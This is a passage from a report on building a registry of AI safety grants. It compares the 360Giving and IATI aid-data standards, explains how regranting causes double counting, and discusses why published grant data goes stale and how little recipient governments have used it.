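| In proportion to its share of the $71 million | $3.3 million | $31.45 million |
| Not at all | $0 | $34.75 million |

The middle row is a guess, and published figures don't show which row is closest. Coefficient Giving has given BlueDot other grants, including about $5 million that Open Philanthropy announced in 2024 and money to take over its career transition programme in September 2026. BlueDot may have used any of these for its own grants. The possible overlap grows as BlueDot makes more grants. Later totals on BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page add up to about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants, some for biosecurity.

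BlueDot itself might not know exactly which donor's money funded which grant, because general support from several donors can sit in the same account. To fill in a linking field, it would have to adopt a rule, such as dividing each month's grants among donors in proportion to what they had given. Any reasonable rule would work for a registry, provided BlueDot published it and applied it consistently.

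A cruder solution is to leave out every regranter's grants when adding up new money. This gives the right total if all of the regranter's donors are in the registry. But if some of BlueDot's donors don't publish, the total leaves out their money. With the linking field, a registry could keep grants that came from unlisted donors and drop only those whose money is already counted.

A grant can also be counted twice without any regranting. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving both list the BlueDot grant, so anyone who copied both databases without matching their entries would record $51.2 million. Platforms cause a similar problem. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the $7.05 million that Manifund reports for the same period presumably includes them.

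*Announcing Trace* puts AI safety funding since 2003 at $2.8 billion, across more than 4,500 grants. Its sources include grant lists from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot, tax filings, and recipients' disclosures. The total will be too high unless Manifund has removed the overlaps among these sources. Manifund says that repeated funding in its funder bulletin shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is fair while Coefficient Giving gives hundreds of millions of dollars and BlueDot regrants about ten million, but the error will grow if more money goes through regranters.

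### 360Giving's smaller record

360Giving, the British grantmakers' format, requires only ten fields. Eight are the same for every grant: an identifier, title, description, currency, amount awarded, award date, and the funder's identifier and name. The other two identify the recipient. Funders can also use more than 50 optional fields to add locations, planned dates or details of the grant programme.

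Most funders can put all of this in a single spreadsheet with a row for each grant. Those with more complicated data can use extra tables from 360Giving, including separate ones for commitments and disbursements. To create a grant identifier, a funder puts its own prefix before its reference number, and 360Giving suggests that funders without reference numbers number their grants from one. 360Giving's *Governance and Revision Control* includes keeping the barrier to entry low among its stated principles.

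Azavea's *360Giving Data Standard*, an undated profile from the standard's early years, counted 32 grantmakers publishing data and several local councils committed to joining them. That is a respectable start for a voluntary scheme in one country, but the count is too old to show how many publish now.

360Giving offers publishers a free tool that checks their files. According to 360Giving's *Check data quality*, the tool reports whether a file follows the standard, which of the ten required fields are missing, and how many grants each problem affects. If only a few rows have the same error, it shows where they are. A small charity can use that information to fix its spreadsheet without a programmer. But the tool can't detect that a funder typed $50,000 instead of $500,000, or left a grant out.

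The simple format doesn't show how a grant is spread over time. The BlueDot grant would be one row with an award date in June 2025, so a chart of annual giving would put all $25.6 million in 2025. Spread evenly over three years, the grant would be about $8.5 million a year. The required fields also don't include what the funder plans to give next.

They don't deal with regranting either. People in 360Giving's community were discussing a field for it by March 2019, and the standard now has an optional code for marking a grant as intended for redistribution. There are seven types, and a grant can have only one. A reader could see from the code that BlueDot might pass on some of its money, but not how much, or which of BlueDot's 1,276 grants the money paid for.

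IATI can represent all of these things, but the extra detail is useful only when publishers supply it in the same way. Davis and Coe found that some donors gave a long list of transactions, others only commitments and disbursements, and others only a yearly budget, which made project finances hard to compare. Their analysis took about eight days per country. Scott quotes David Megginson, one of the standard's early architects, who argued that the difficulty lies in the data itself: "There's no format that will make this stuff easy."

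For AI safety, 360Giving's ten core fields look like the better starting point. Good Ventures already offers its database as a spreadsheet with each grant's name, recipient, topic, date and amount. Adding identifiers for the grant, funder and recipient would give it most of the ten. A registry could also require regranters to fill in one field from IATI, the identifier of the grant that the money came from. An organisation the size of BlueDot could manage that, and a donor who makes five grants a year would never need the field.

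### Fields that AI safety would need

The most obvious addition is a code for the type of work, since a donor worried about a shortage of governance research can't use a total that includes interpretability. Four codes could be enough (technical research, governance, training and other), with percentages for organisations that do several types of work. Funders' existing groupings don't show the type of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, divided its 2026 round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and an outsider can't tell from those names whether a grant pays for technical work.

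Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, is hard to value when it is donated directly. In May 2025 Good Ventures listed a grant of $2.6 million to the University of California, Berkeley for compute, which a registry can easily record as money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to AI safety and security research in Britain. At $50 million a year, that would make NVIDIA a larger donor than most of the funds Manifund tracks. But if the valuation uses NVIDIA's retail prices, the gift may cost the company much less, and researchers can't spend it on salaries. A registry should list gifts in kind separately from cash and state the quantity, the period and who set the value. The same would apply to the data company Mercor, whose $5 million safety fund can provide part of its support as time from experts on Mercor's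 own platform.

Some funders also invest in companies. Open Philanthropy described its database as covering both grants and "impact investments". Aid records already have a field that distinguishes grants from loans, but AI safety has produced a more unusual arrangement. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that by default it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. One payment can therefore be both an investment in an AI company and a gift to a malaria charity. A registry that listed both as spending would count the money twice, and the value of the shares could change at any time. The registry would need to record the cash invested and who received the shares, and link the two records.

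Finally, a registry has to separate recommended grants from paid ones. Open Philanthropy writes on its page for BlueDot's 2024 grant that it "recommended" the money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes recommendations. The fund's 2026 main round came to $64.58 million when it announced the results on 30 September, but $63.13 million two weeks later. In between, the fund had publicly withdrawn one recommendation, although it had already paid the same researcher an earlier grant.

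The gap between the amount promised and the amount paid can be much larger. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Small grants can also change after they are awarded. BlueDot Impact pays a rapid grant only after the recipient submits a claim (*Rapid Grants*), and it asks recipients of career transition grants to return unspent money if they find a full-time job early (*Career Transition Grants*). IATI's commitment and disbursement entries cover part of this sequence. An AI safety record would also need dated entries for recommendations, withdrawals and returned money, so that a grant that fell through doesn't stay in the total.

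## Why does published grant data go out of date?

A registry shows that a grant was withdrawn or returned only if somebody goes back and updates the record. Most organisations that publish to IATI rarely do. IATI recommends updating data at least every quarter. Its strategic plan for 2020 to 2025 aimed for 69.8% of publishers to do this by 2023, but according to IATI (2024), 13.8% did.

### How much of the data is current?

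The share fell every year. IATI put it at 26.3% in 2020 and 20.1% in 2021, and by 2022 it was down to 15.6%.

Borisova and Hurley cited the 13.8% figure in an independent evaluation of the plan. According to IATI's (2025) summary, they credited IATI with improving its data and tools but concluded that the plan had not brought the transformation it promised. The achievements in the summary are mostly tools, such as the validator and the rebuilt datastore. IATI's own monitoring is less encouraging about the data, since only 20.3% of publishers raised their quality scores or kept a perfect one in 2023, against a target of 59%.

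The 13.8% figure somewhat overstates the problem. IATI takes it from its Dashboard, a public website that tracks each publisher's data. A publisher that has been publishing for more than a year counts as quarterly if it has updated its data in at least three of the past 12 months, and at least once in the last four. IATI detects updates only from transaction dates, so a new budget or a corrected description doesn't count. A foundation that pays all its grants each December could fail the test even if its records were perfect.

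Organisations also stay on the list after they stop publishing. *Who should publish aid data, and why?* (Tilley, 2024) counted 1,641 registered publishers in April 2024, of which 230 (14%) were updating at least quarterly and 900 had published nothing new for a year. Only about 450 had recorded any spending for 2023, so roughly half of those were updating at least quarterly, though this excludes any that were still spending money but had stopped reporting it.

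Some of the 900 publishers probably ran a single project, finished it and had nothing to add. Others gave up halfway. A reader can't easily tell which, because the file stops changing in both cases. Finished publishers also stay on the list, so the percentage would fall as their number grew, even if every active publisher kept to its schedule.

Tilley found that 35 organisations accounted for 95% of the aid flows recorded in 2023, and many of the largest publish regularly. Totals for the whole system are therefore fairly current, but data on the last step, where a donor's money reaches local charities, is more likely to be old. Some large donors also pause their publishing, as Switzerland, Spain and Australia did in 2023.

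### IATI's 2025 review of its data

IATI still cited the 13.8% figure in the annual report it published in 2026. Its State of the Data Review 2025 has newer figures, but they use different cut-offs.

Open Data Services, the company that runs IATI's technology, did the analysis, examining the whole dataset on three themes (documents, organisations and timeliness). It put the results in online notebooks where publishers could look themselves up, presented them in a webinar, and held a second session for publishers and users to discuss them. The company has some interest in how the data looks, but it published its code, so anyone can check the results.

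IATI's *Nearly 900,000 Activities Reveal the Need for Timely Data* (2025) covers the timeliness of 884,074 activities. Twelve organisations updated weekly and held 11% of the activities. The 53 that updated at least monthly were 3% of publishers but held 51.57% of the activities. Some of those records may still be out of date, because a publisher can add new payments every month without updating its older projects.

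Each record has a field that is supposed to show when the publisher last changed that record. The review found that many organisations reset this date on every record whenever they republish their file. A record that nobody has looked at for three years can therefore carry last week's date, and anyone sorting by that field will mistake it for a recent one.

IATI's records link to documents on publishers' websites rather than storing copies. If a publisher reorganises its site, a link can break even if nobody has changed the IATI file. The reviewers' software could not access almost a quarter of the documents because websites blocked it, and nearly a fifth for other reasons.

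IATI advises publishers to link directly to documents rather than to web pages about them, to use secure web addresses, and to keep the links public, which suggests what goes wrong. A link to a web page may work and still leave the reader searching for the file. People can probably open many of the blocked documents in a browser, so the 57% that the software could open understates what a patient reader could see. IATI has discussed a central store for the documents, but it was still only an idea at the end of 2025.

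### How a record goes stale

Organisations often start publishing because someone else wants them to. IATI's *Secretariat Implementation Update (2025)* (2025) reports that most requests for help in the first half of 2025 came from organisations responding to a donor's requirement or an outside assessment. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, introduced such a requirement late that year. Requests to the support desk averaged 155 a month in 2025, 44% more than in 2024, and reached 238 in November.

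When a small organisation publishes data to satisfy a funder, it sets up an account, works out how to make the file, publishes it and treats the project as finished. Updating the file never becomes part of anyone's normal work, which IATI (2024) gives as one reason small publishers fall behind.

Published data can go out of date when the person who made the file leaves or the organisation replaces the software that produced it. The clearest example in IATI's reports is a change to website security. A number of publishers have installed software that blocks automated visitors, and it often blocks IATI's systems too. An IT department can cut off access to an agency's aid data this way without knowing that the data exists.

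An organisation may not notice that its published data is out of date, because it runs its projects from internal systems and has no need to read its own IATI file. Publishers can be quick to fix mistakes once they see them. Straight after the first timeliness webinar, several contacted IATI to ask about errors in their data. An agency that uses its own published data has more chances to spot mistakes. Germany's development ministry told IATI that building a public portal on the data had made people inside the ministry more aware of it. The ministry still went on to publish less about its plans, so using the data probably does more to correct mistakes than to prevent decisions to withhold information.

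Outsiders could point out errors, but IATI has never had a good system for this. It planned to measure whether people who reported problems were satisfied with the response, but hadn't set up a process to collect the figures. In IATI's *Data Use Publishing Workshop* (2023), staff said they contacted publishers when users reported problems, and listed systematic outreach as work still to be done. Two years later, IATI still had no capacity for it. A mistake can remain indefinitely unless a user finds it, reports it and gets the publisher to act.

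A lack of readers can't fully explain why grant data goes out of date, because the economic statistics that governments and investors rely on have many more readers and are also getting later. *Behind Schedule* (Quast, 2025) tracked how well countries kept to the release schedules they had accepted under the International Monetary Fund's data standards. Timely releases had declined notably since 2017, and data on government finances was a persistent problem.

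Data can also go out of date when funding is cut. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026), the supply of up-to-date humanitarian data shrank in 11 of 20 categories in 2025, after funding cuts. The overall drop was small because data teams made stopgap arrangements and concentrated on the countries in crisis.

### What each remedy can catch

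IATI has two automatic tools for finding bad data, the Validator and the Dashboard. The Aid Transparency Index adds outside scrutiny of the largest donors.

| Problem | Validator | Dashboard | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is blank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher has stopped updating | No | Yes | Yes |
| A document labelled as an evaluation is something else | No | No | Sometimes, from a sample |
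| An amount is wrong but plausible | No | No | Probably not |

Since late 2022 the Validator has shown publishers which of their activities contain critical errors. In IATI's survey for 2023, 87.5% of its users were satisfied with it. But the share of publishers that reduced the number of error types in their data, or stayed at zero, fell from 32.6% to 30.7% that year. Some of those errors are trivial, because the rules are rigid.

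About three-quarters of publishers filled in every required field in 2023, but only half of those spending more than $1 billion a year did. A single gap is enough to fail this test, and an agency with thousands of activities has many more chances to leave one. The Validator is good at finding such gaps but much less useful for spotting files that are no longer updated, since a file that was correct three years ago can still pass today.

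The Dashboard shows when a publisher has stopped updating its data, but IATI explains that it does not evaluate the data's content. IATI (2021) proposed a new Data Quality Index that would count "meaningful updates", which might have exposed publishers that republished the same file with a new date. The work was delayed when IATI changed hosts, and staff eventually deferred it to the next strategic plan.

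The Dashboard's own data has also gone out of date. Publish What You Fund's *Figuring out Fixes for the IATI Dashboard and Publishing Errors*, written when IATI had about half as many publishers as it does now, reports that nobody had refreshed it for two months.

Publish What You Fund's *Salvaging the 50m global aid dataset* argues that the two tools seem to slow the decline in data quality but don't prevent it. The organization was making a case for its own Index at the time, but IATI's figures support the claim.

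The Index's manual checks find some problems that software misses, but they are too expensive to extend to every publisher. Tilley, who helps run the Index, said in 2024 that it couldn't expand beyond its existing 50 organisations without substantial extra resources. Checking only 50 would leave out nearly all of IATI's publishers, though not most of the money.

Outside reviews can also have a short-lived effect. Publish What You Fund's *Progress and Gaps* (2025) reports that British government departments published another 500 activities, worth £468 million, while the organisation was reviewing them in 2025. Their publishing had dipped after the 2020 review, so a review every five years seems to produce a burst of updates rather than regular publishing.

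None of the automatic checks can find a project that the publisher left out. Detecting an omission requires comparing the file with a total from another source, such as audited accounts. The British review made this comparison and found that most of the departments' aid was missing.

In January 2026, IATI (2026) proposed to judge data quality by what users need. Every publisher would meet a small set of shared expectations, plus others specific to its type of organisation. IATI consulted governments, donors and charities during the year, and in July it was still consulting charities on the recommendations. It planned to build the new measures into the Dashboard.

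This approach could identify data that is valid and regularly published but doesn't help its intended users, such as a donor's monthly payments with no budget for next year. It would also be fairer to small charities. But if IATI required only yearly updates from small charities, more publishers would meet the target without their data becoming any more current. Users want more frequent updates. At a workshop that IATI and the African Development Bank held in Abidjan in June 2025, more than two-thirds of the government participants called monthly updates essential.

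### Who pays for the upkeep?

IATI is struggling to cover its costs. In 2025 it took in $3.44 million and spent $4.09 million, and its cash fell from $2.35 million to $1.69 million. Its spending included about $743,000 on technical infrastructure and $431,000 on support for publishers and users.

Organisations can publish IATI data without being members, so a small group pays for a service that many use. In 2025, IATI had 71 members in good standing and 1,754 publishers. A donor government or development bank pays $85,000 a year, while a partner country pays $2,200. If all 26 members in the donor category paid the full rate, they would provide $2.2 million, two-thirds of the year's membership income. IATI therefore depends mostly on donors, and many of them are cutting their aid budgets.

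IATI has kept its fees at 2016 levels, and it estimates that inflation has cut their value by a third. Moving to new hosts and reforming its governance cost more than $1 million and used up nearly all of its surplus. According to the evaluation of the 2020–2025 plan, IATI could become insolvent without major reforms. IATI's board warned in a proposal that the money would run out in 2026 or early 2027 if nobody acted.

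Members agreed to cut $750,000 from the budget and to raise fees from 2027. They voted on a proposal, set out in Schepers's *Closing Remarks*, to raise fees by 17.6% in 2027 and then by about 5% a year until 2030. Together, these rises would bring a donor's fee to about $115,000, 35% more than now. A fee that has lost a third of its value needs a 50% rise to recover it, so even in 2030 donors would pay less in real terms than they did in 2016.

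The plan for 2026 to 2030 costs $17 million, or $19 million with management fees. The higher figure is about $3.8 million a year, slightly less than IATI spent in 2025. The secretariat hopes to recruit eight more full-paying members by 2030 and to get contributions from five large publishers that aren't members. IATI's *MA Paper on Minimum Viable Service Product* describes a reduced service for 2026 in case the money doesn't come in, which would cost $3.08 million and cover only staff and IT. On its 2025 budget, IATI couldn't afford to follow up systematically with publishers, so it is unlikely to start on a smaller one.

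The backers of an AI safety grant registry would have to pay somebody to ask funders for missing updates every year, even though the registry would be far smaller and cheaper to run than one for aid. It is harder to raise money for this work than for a launch.

### Do AI tools remove the need for clean reporting?

Much of the time people spend on aid data goes to reading documents and matching names, and AI can now do both cheaply. Britain's FCDO has developed DevExplorer, a tool that uses large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to analyse nearly 500,000 documents linked in IATI records. It can summarise evaluations and annual reviews, find common themes and draw together lessons from many projects. Germany's BMZ uses an AI tool called ChecKI to help make the project descriptions it publishes to IATI clearer.

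A strict format matters less now than it did when IATI began. A funder could list its grants on an ordinary web page, and a language model could put them into standard fields and match the different names used for each recipient.

Tools like DevExplorer rely on the links in IATI records, so their software has to be able to open the linked pages. In the 2025 review, little more than half of those links could be opened automatically. AI services also requested IATI's data more often in 2025, which added to the cost of upkeep, and the secretariat began looking at how to limit that cost.

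In November 2026 the World Bank's *Better data first, then AI* argued that funders need to fix their data before governments can rely on AI to analyse it. According to the paper, AI can't make up for missing, wrong or outdated information, and poor data can lead it to give confident but wrong answers. The paper calls for funders to publish who provides, manages and receives the money, using shared codes. The World Bank has an interest in this advice, since its fund for low-income countries scored 97.1 in the 2026 Index and made its biggest gain on this kind of data.

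The argument is strongest for missing information. A model can't read a budget that the FCDO hasn't published, or establish which donor's money BlueDot Impact used for a particular grant if BlueDot didn't record it. IATI publishers rarely supply such links. Tilley reports that an earlier search of more than a million activities found only 7,307 links between them, 90% of them added by 30 publishers. A model could suggest more links by comparing amounts and dates, but a registry would have to label them as guesses.

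When information is outdated, there may be a newer source to correct it from. A model could check recipients' websites every week, identify closed projects that are still listed as under way, and draft corrections for the funder to approve. IATI has never had the staff to do this for all its publishers. ChecKI uses AI to improve the data itself, which is another reason to doubt that good data must always come before the use of AI. UNDP's *Strengthening the IATI Data Value Chain* (2026) also recommends addressing quality when publishers enter their data.

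People who compile lists of AI safety grants already use AI to collect and sort records, so funders may not need to learn a complicated format. But usually only the funder and the recipient know whether a grant has been paid in full, reduced or cancelled, so one of them still has to publish that. A dated sentence on a web page would now be enough.

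## Did the governments and groups that receive aid use the data?

For most of IATI's history, few recipient governments and groups used its data. Donors used it mainly to show people at home what they were funding, while many officials and charities in the countries receiving the aid had never heard of it. More governments use it now, and IATI counts 19 as systematic users, but it is hard to tell from that count how much they rely on the data.

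### Who was supposed to use it?

IATI's founders expected almost everyone involved in aid to use the data. The table combines a briefing from IATI, which ICAI reprinted in 2022, with the uses that *Reaching the potential of IATI data* (Ntawiha and Zellmann, 2017) collected from earlier studies.

| Expected user | Expected use | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and planning ministries | Write budgets that take aid into account | Complete, current figures and future budgets |
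| Ministries for health, education and so on | Plan and coordinate services | Results and exact project locations |
| Parliaments | Question the government and donors | Detailed, consistent data from both |
| Local civil society groups | Follow the money and campaign | Locations and names of the organisations doing the work |
| Journalists | Inform the public | Not specified |
| Donors' local offices | Avoid duplicating each other's work | Other donors' plans and spending |

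Each row depends on somebody having the time, skill and motive to look things up. In *Avoiding Data Graveyards*, a 2017 study from the research group AidData, Custer and Sethi warned that people who fund and publish development data tend to imagine ideal users. They borrow the terms "superbureaucrat", for an official who has time to decide everything on evidence, and "supercitizen", for someone who uses data to hold public services to account, and add "superjournalist", for a journalist who is at ease with statistics.

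In early 2016 AidData interviewed nearly 200 officials, donor staff and civil society leaders in Honduras, Timor-Leste and Senegal about how they used development data of all kinds, not only IATI's, when deciding on aid projects. The interviews left out ordinary citizens and members of parliament and covered the people best placed to use data, but even they had trouble with it. Custer and Sethi blamed a "stunted feedback loop", in which the people producing data are far removed from those who are supposed to act on it. Mathew (2026) wrote in *A decade of inquiry about development data* that the gap between producing data and using it persists. AidData has started a new project to find out which development data people use most.

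### What governments did with it

Ntawiha and Zellmann reviewed the existing literature and, in the second half of 2016, interviewed about a dozen officials and specialists remotely. They found "relatively few examples of systematic use". The finding is more believable because they worked for Development Initiatives, which was then helping to run IATI, so they had reason to want a better result. However, a remote study could easily have missed officials who used the data without telling anyone.

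The governments that did use the data mostly used it to fill gaps in their own records. In Madagascar, some donors funded projects from their headquarters and reported nothing locally, so IATI was the main source of information on those projects. Liberia's finance ministry used the data to track outside money during the Ebola crisis. Its staff downloaded the records, matched them to the national development strategy and asked donors' local offices to confirm them before publishing official aid reports. Myanmar went furthest by building its public aid database, Mohinga, around the IATI standard.

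Little had changed four years later. For *Evaluating aid transparency*, an evaluation for the Hewlett Foundation, Glennie, Culver and colleagues (2021) interviewed people across the aid system and studied Ghana and Tanzania in detail. They concluded that people in recipient countries "hardly use" the data. Those who knew of IATI were mostly in finance ministries and a few civil society groups. People who used aid data did so more often to check other figures than to press for change.

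Some governments that receive aid have used IATI data, according to ICAI. Chad's finance ministry used it in a report on international finance that went to parliament with the 2021 finance bill. Lesotho has used it since 2017–18 for an annual map of donor money, and Nigeria used it in preparing its medium-term spending plan. ICAI took these cases from IATI's own publications, and it found no substantial study of whether the data had made governments' use of aid more effective.

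### Charities, journalists and donors

Local groups used the data even less. Ntawiha and Zellmann found two documented attempts to use it to monitor aid in recipient countries, both by Kenyan organisations. The National Taxpayers Association checked on British-funded charity projects, apparently with very good results, but it was hard to tell whether IATI data had contributed. Aidspan, a watchdog for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, had to limit its effort because the data lacked detail about the organisations carrying out the work. *Transparency and performance*, an evidence review on the British government's website, also found very little evidence that citizens and civil society in recipient countries were using aid data effectively to hold anyone to account.

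The clearest case of press use comes from Britain, a donor country. Swanson, Rudow and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory of IATI Training Materials and Data-use Tools*, tracked online mentions of IATI from August to December 2020. Mentions jumped when the *Guardian* reported that Britain had cut aid to education by about a quarter, a figure based on IATI data.

Swanson's team also surveyed users and got 30 replies, mostly from charities. Seventeen respondents used the data to track spending and 14 used it for research, but only two used it to coordinate aid within a country. The survey was small, and people with no interest in IATI were unlikely to answer it. But IATI's web traffic also suggested limited use in recipient countries, since the three countries with the most users were all donors: Britain, the United States and the Netherlands.

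Donors used the data most. Ntawiha and Zellmann counted at least 12 portals that donors had built with it, mainly for audiences in their own countries. Donors planned with each other's data much less often, so Development Gateway, a nonprofit that builds data systems for governments, and Publish What You Fund tested this use in pilots with the American and British aid agencies. They identified the farming projects in several countries and described who was doing what and where.

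Davis and Coe, who reported on the pilots in January 2018, say that USAID's office in Senegal used its report when deciding where to scale back without leaving gaps. The office estimated that it had already known roughly half of the report's contents. Staff at headquarters learned who was working on fisheries in Senegal, which they had not been able to find out from USAID's own systems. British officials also found the overview useful, though they couldn't use it to answer their question about crops.

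The pilots therefore showed that donors could use incomplete data if somebody else spent eight days per country preparing it. Neither agency still exists. Britain merged its aid ministry into the foreign ministry in 2020, and USAID closed in 2025. If AI did much of the reading, the same analysis would now take people less time.

### What got in the way

Before the pilots, Development Gateway and its partners asked agriculture specialists at donors, charities and foundations what information they needed. Most of it was already in IATI or could be published there. Yet most of the specialists had never heard of IATI, had never tried it, or had tried it and found it too hard to use, according to *What will it take for IATI to bear fruit?* (Davis, 2017).

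The format put off some people who tried to use the data. *Accessing Aid Information through the User's Lens*, an undated Publish What You Fund article that uses figures for 2016, describes how the organisation's staff tested American data as ordinary users. Each agency had published a well-organised file of its total budgets and country strategies, but d-portal showed only individual projects, so users had to read the XML to see the rest. The same was true of every publisher's file, so Publish What You Fund built a browser extension to display them.

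One respondent told Swanson and colleagues that finding out how much each donor had given one country in one period meant exporting the data to a spreadsheet, merging columns, deleting parts and looking up codes. The researchers found 27 tools for using the data, but 23 worked in only one language. IATI has since improved its search tool, and 13 of 17 partner country respondents in its survey for 2023 rated its simpler country tool highly.

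Even clean IATI data doesn't match the categories in a national budget. IATI's usual sector codes come from the OECD, whereas a finance ministry divides its budget by ministry and programme. An official has to decide, for example, whether a school meals project belongs to education, health or agriculture.

The years differ too. Suppose Britain, whose financial year starts in April, budgets £12 million for a project in Uganda in 2026/27 and £6 million in 2027/28. Uganda's year starts in July, so its 2026/27 budget covers nine months of the first British year and three months of the second:

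(9/12 × £12 million) + (3/12 × £6 million) = £10.5 million

That works only if Britain spends evenly. If it pays the whole £12 million in May 2026, the money arrives before Uganda's financial year begins, and the correct figure for that year is £1.5 million. Quarterly budgets would largely solve the problem, and IATI allows them, but publishers can give a single annual figure instead. Officials also have to convert currencies, and many would rather have project descriptions in their own language.

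Many governments already had national databases, known as aid information management systems, into which donors' local offices enter details of their projects. These entries were often more current and complete than IATI's, according to Ntawiha and Zellmann, and officials knew whom to call about them. Using IATI as well could mean doing the work twice.

A senior official in Bangladesh's finance ministry told IATI that he wanted donors to import their IATI records into the government's aid database rather than enter the data by hand. Trials in Bangladesh and several African countries showed that the software could do this. But someone first had to compare each donor's IATI records with what the database already held, and ministries had few people to spare. By 2023, ten countries had told IATI that their national systems included its data. IATI didn't measure how often they updated the data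 or how much they used it.

When the two sources disagreed, officials had reason to trust the local one. Some respondents to Swanson's survey said that donors' own country offices didn't recognise the figures published by their headquarters and so wouldn't use them. An official who called to check a number might find that nobody in the capital could explain it. The tools can also introduce discrepancies. One publisher complained to IATI that the country tool missed some of its data and made its spending look too low. Glennie and colleagues found that donors rarely repeated an error once someone had pointed it out, but users will only point out errors if they trust the data enough to query it.

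Distrust of other sources can also lead governments to use IATI data. In IATI's survey for 2023, a respondent from Niger said that the government relied on IATI data for its annual budget reports because the figures from the country's own project managers were unreliable.

Information on results was another gap. When finance officials in Malawi showed village chiefs and local groups how to use the country's aid database, people almost immediately asked what the projects had achieved. Davis (2017), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Using IATI Results Data*, describes an exercise in which evaluation specialists in Washington looked through project records for successes, failures and ideas to copy. Some figures had no units, so "50" could have been a percentage or a sum of money. The attached evaluations were more useful, but nobody found a lesson they could apply to another project. The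 exercise was informal and took place at a conference, but the participants were better trained for the task than most of the people IATI hoped to reach.

Other questions went unanswered because publishers had left out the necessary facts. Only about 36% of the projects in the USAID pilot had a location, and far fewer did in the British pilot. Many of those locations were just the capital or the centre of the country, which doesn't help a health ministry choose a district for a clinic. Publish What You Fund's test found that almost half of the State Department's 2016 finances were missing from the data. Users in 2020 also complained about the absence of China, an important donor, which better formatting could not fix.

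### The 19 governments

In December 2024, IATI published a count of 19 governments "reported to the IATI Secretariat" as using the data systematically for decisions in 2023. The monitoring report gives examples of such use, including preparing aid reports, analysing total funding and drawing up medium-term spending plans, but doesn't give a minimum level of use. A ministry that consults the data once a year for a report could apparently count the same as one that uses it every month.

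The same report lists ten countries with IATI data in their national systems and 11 governments that have cited it in policy documents. The 19 are varied. Only three of them, Nigeria, Nepal and Somalia, are on both lists, and five are on neither. One of the five is Chad, whose finance ministry clearly has used the data, so the lists must miss some real users. Myanmar has IATI data in its national system but isn't among the 19. The army took power there in 2021, four years after Ntawiha and Zellmann called it perhaps the most advanced user.

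In March 2023, Publish What You Fund reported six systematic users. It is unlikely that 13 more governments changed how they worked in so short a time, so some of the rise probably comes from IATI hearing about existing users. Visits to the country tool, which IATI designed largely for these governments, fell by a fifth in 2023 to 3,401, about half the target. Governments can get the data in other ways, but 3,401 visits is low for a tool open to the whole world.

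Still, some of the use is substantial. Liberia reported that it had used the data to prepare its 2024 budget and was using it in quarterly aid reports. Sierra Leone had to use it in an emergency.

When the United States paused its foreign aid in early 2025, Sierra Leone's finance ministry used past and current IATI data, including budgets for future spending, to work out what the country might lose. It estimated a loss of about $22.7 million a year from USAID-supported programmes and identified further risks to money channelled through international organisations. According to IATI, the analysis informed immediate budget decisions, and the government raised health's share of the budget from 7% in 2024 to 9% in 2025.

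This is close to what IATI's founders had in mind, because the ministry didn't have to wait for donors to report what they had already spent. The data's influence on the health budget is harder to judge. Sierra Leone's budget year begins in January, before the pause, so the government may already have planned part of the increase. The account also comes from the ministry's own presentation at an IATI event. The estimate itself is easier to believe, since it needed only a list of American projects and their budgets. It would be harder to repeat now that the State Department's project data leaves out budgets.

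In its plan for 2026 to 2030, IATI (2025) acknowledges a persistent "usability gap" and a "growing, but still unmet, demand" from governments. In a presentation to members, it listed "the data is underused" among its lessons from the previous five years. IATI now aims to make the data a routine part of national budgeting by 2030, which would take far more work with individual ministries than it has been able to afford.

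### Was the data too poor, or did too few people want it?

Bad data stopped some users. Aidspan and the British officials each tried to answer a specific question and found that the data didn't contain the facts they needed. At the 2025 workshop in Abidjan, West African governments named data quality as one of the main barriers to using it. Every participant also rated budgets for the coming year as essential or important, but several large donors have stopped publishing these figures in full.

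But people have to know the data to complain about its quality, and most of the intended users didn't know it. Missing locations can't have put off the agriculture specialists who had never opened IATI, though some had heard that it was difficult. USAID's office in Senegal used flawed data once others had prepared it. Use hasn't closely followed quality over time either. In 2023 the number of governments that IATI counted as users passed its target, while the share of publishers updating every quarter fell again. That comparison is only suggestive, because the count is loose and the biggest donors update more often than most.

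IATI did ask users what they wanted. It held six regional consultations with partner countries in 2009 and then ran pilots in four of those countries. Governments said they wanted better information on aid, and they have kept saying so. But IATI didn't establish whether officials would change their routines to get it from a new international source. David Hall-Matthews, who had worked at Publish What You Fund, told Ntawiha and Zellmann that recipient countries wanted information but "they do not all use IATI". According to Glennie and colleagues, the assumption that publishing data online would lead people to use it was "not borne out".

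For local civil society and journalists, the evidence favours the second explanation. IATI's early documents listed them as users, but few tried the data, and those who did needed local detail that a donor's headquarters often doesn't have. Finance ministries, by contrast, needed a few kinds of information, mainly next year's budgets and the projects of donors with no local office, and they wanted it in their own systems. Poor data quality matters a great deal for them because the data is weakest on future spending, which they need most.

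Demand for the data has also changed since 2008. Glennie and colleagues, citing Ghana and Tanzania, report that aid has fallen from 10–15% of national income at the turn of the century to 2–5%. In *Evaluating our Aid Transparency Grants Cluster*, the Hewlett Foundation called use within recipient countries "limited and anecdotal at best" and decided that a separate campaign to increase it wasn't viable. It argued that governments had little reason to pay much attention because aid had become a smaller part of their budgets. Sierra Leone's experience four years later suggests that a sudden cut in aid can give governments a reason to pay attention.

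Backers of an AI safety registry could test demand before asking any funder to adopt a new format. They could copy the pilots by finding a few funders with decisions to make, compiling lists of relevant grants by hand and seeing whether the funders use the lists. A funder that ignores a list prepared for it probably won't search a registry.

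## Has publishing grants changed where money goes?

Nobody seems to have measured whether IATI changed how donors or governments divide up aid. The nearest evidence is an experiment in Malawi, where politicians who learned which schools already had aid became somewhat more likely to choose other schools. Studies of transparency in general have linked it to less corruption and, under some conditions, to better projects, but neither result means that money was better allocated. Trackers of medical research funding resemble a registry of AI safety grants more closely than IATI does, but most claims about their influence come from the people who run them.

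### From a published record to a better grant

Publishing a grant can improve a later one only if five things happen:

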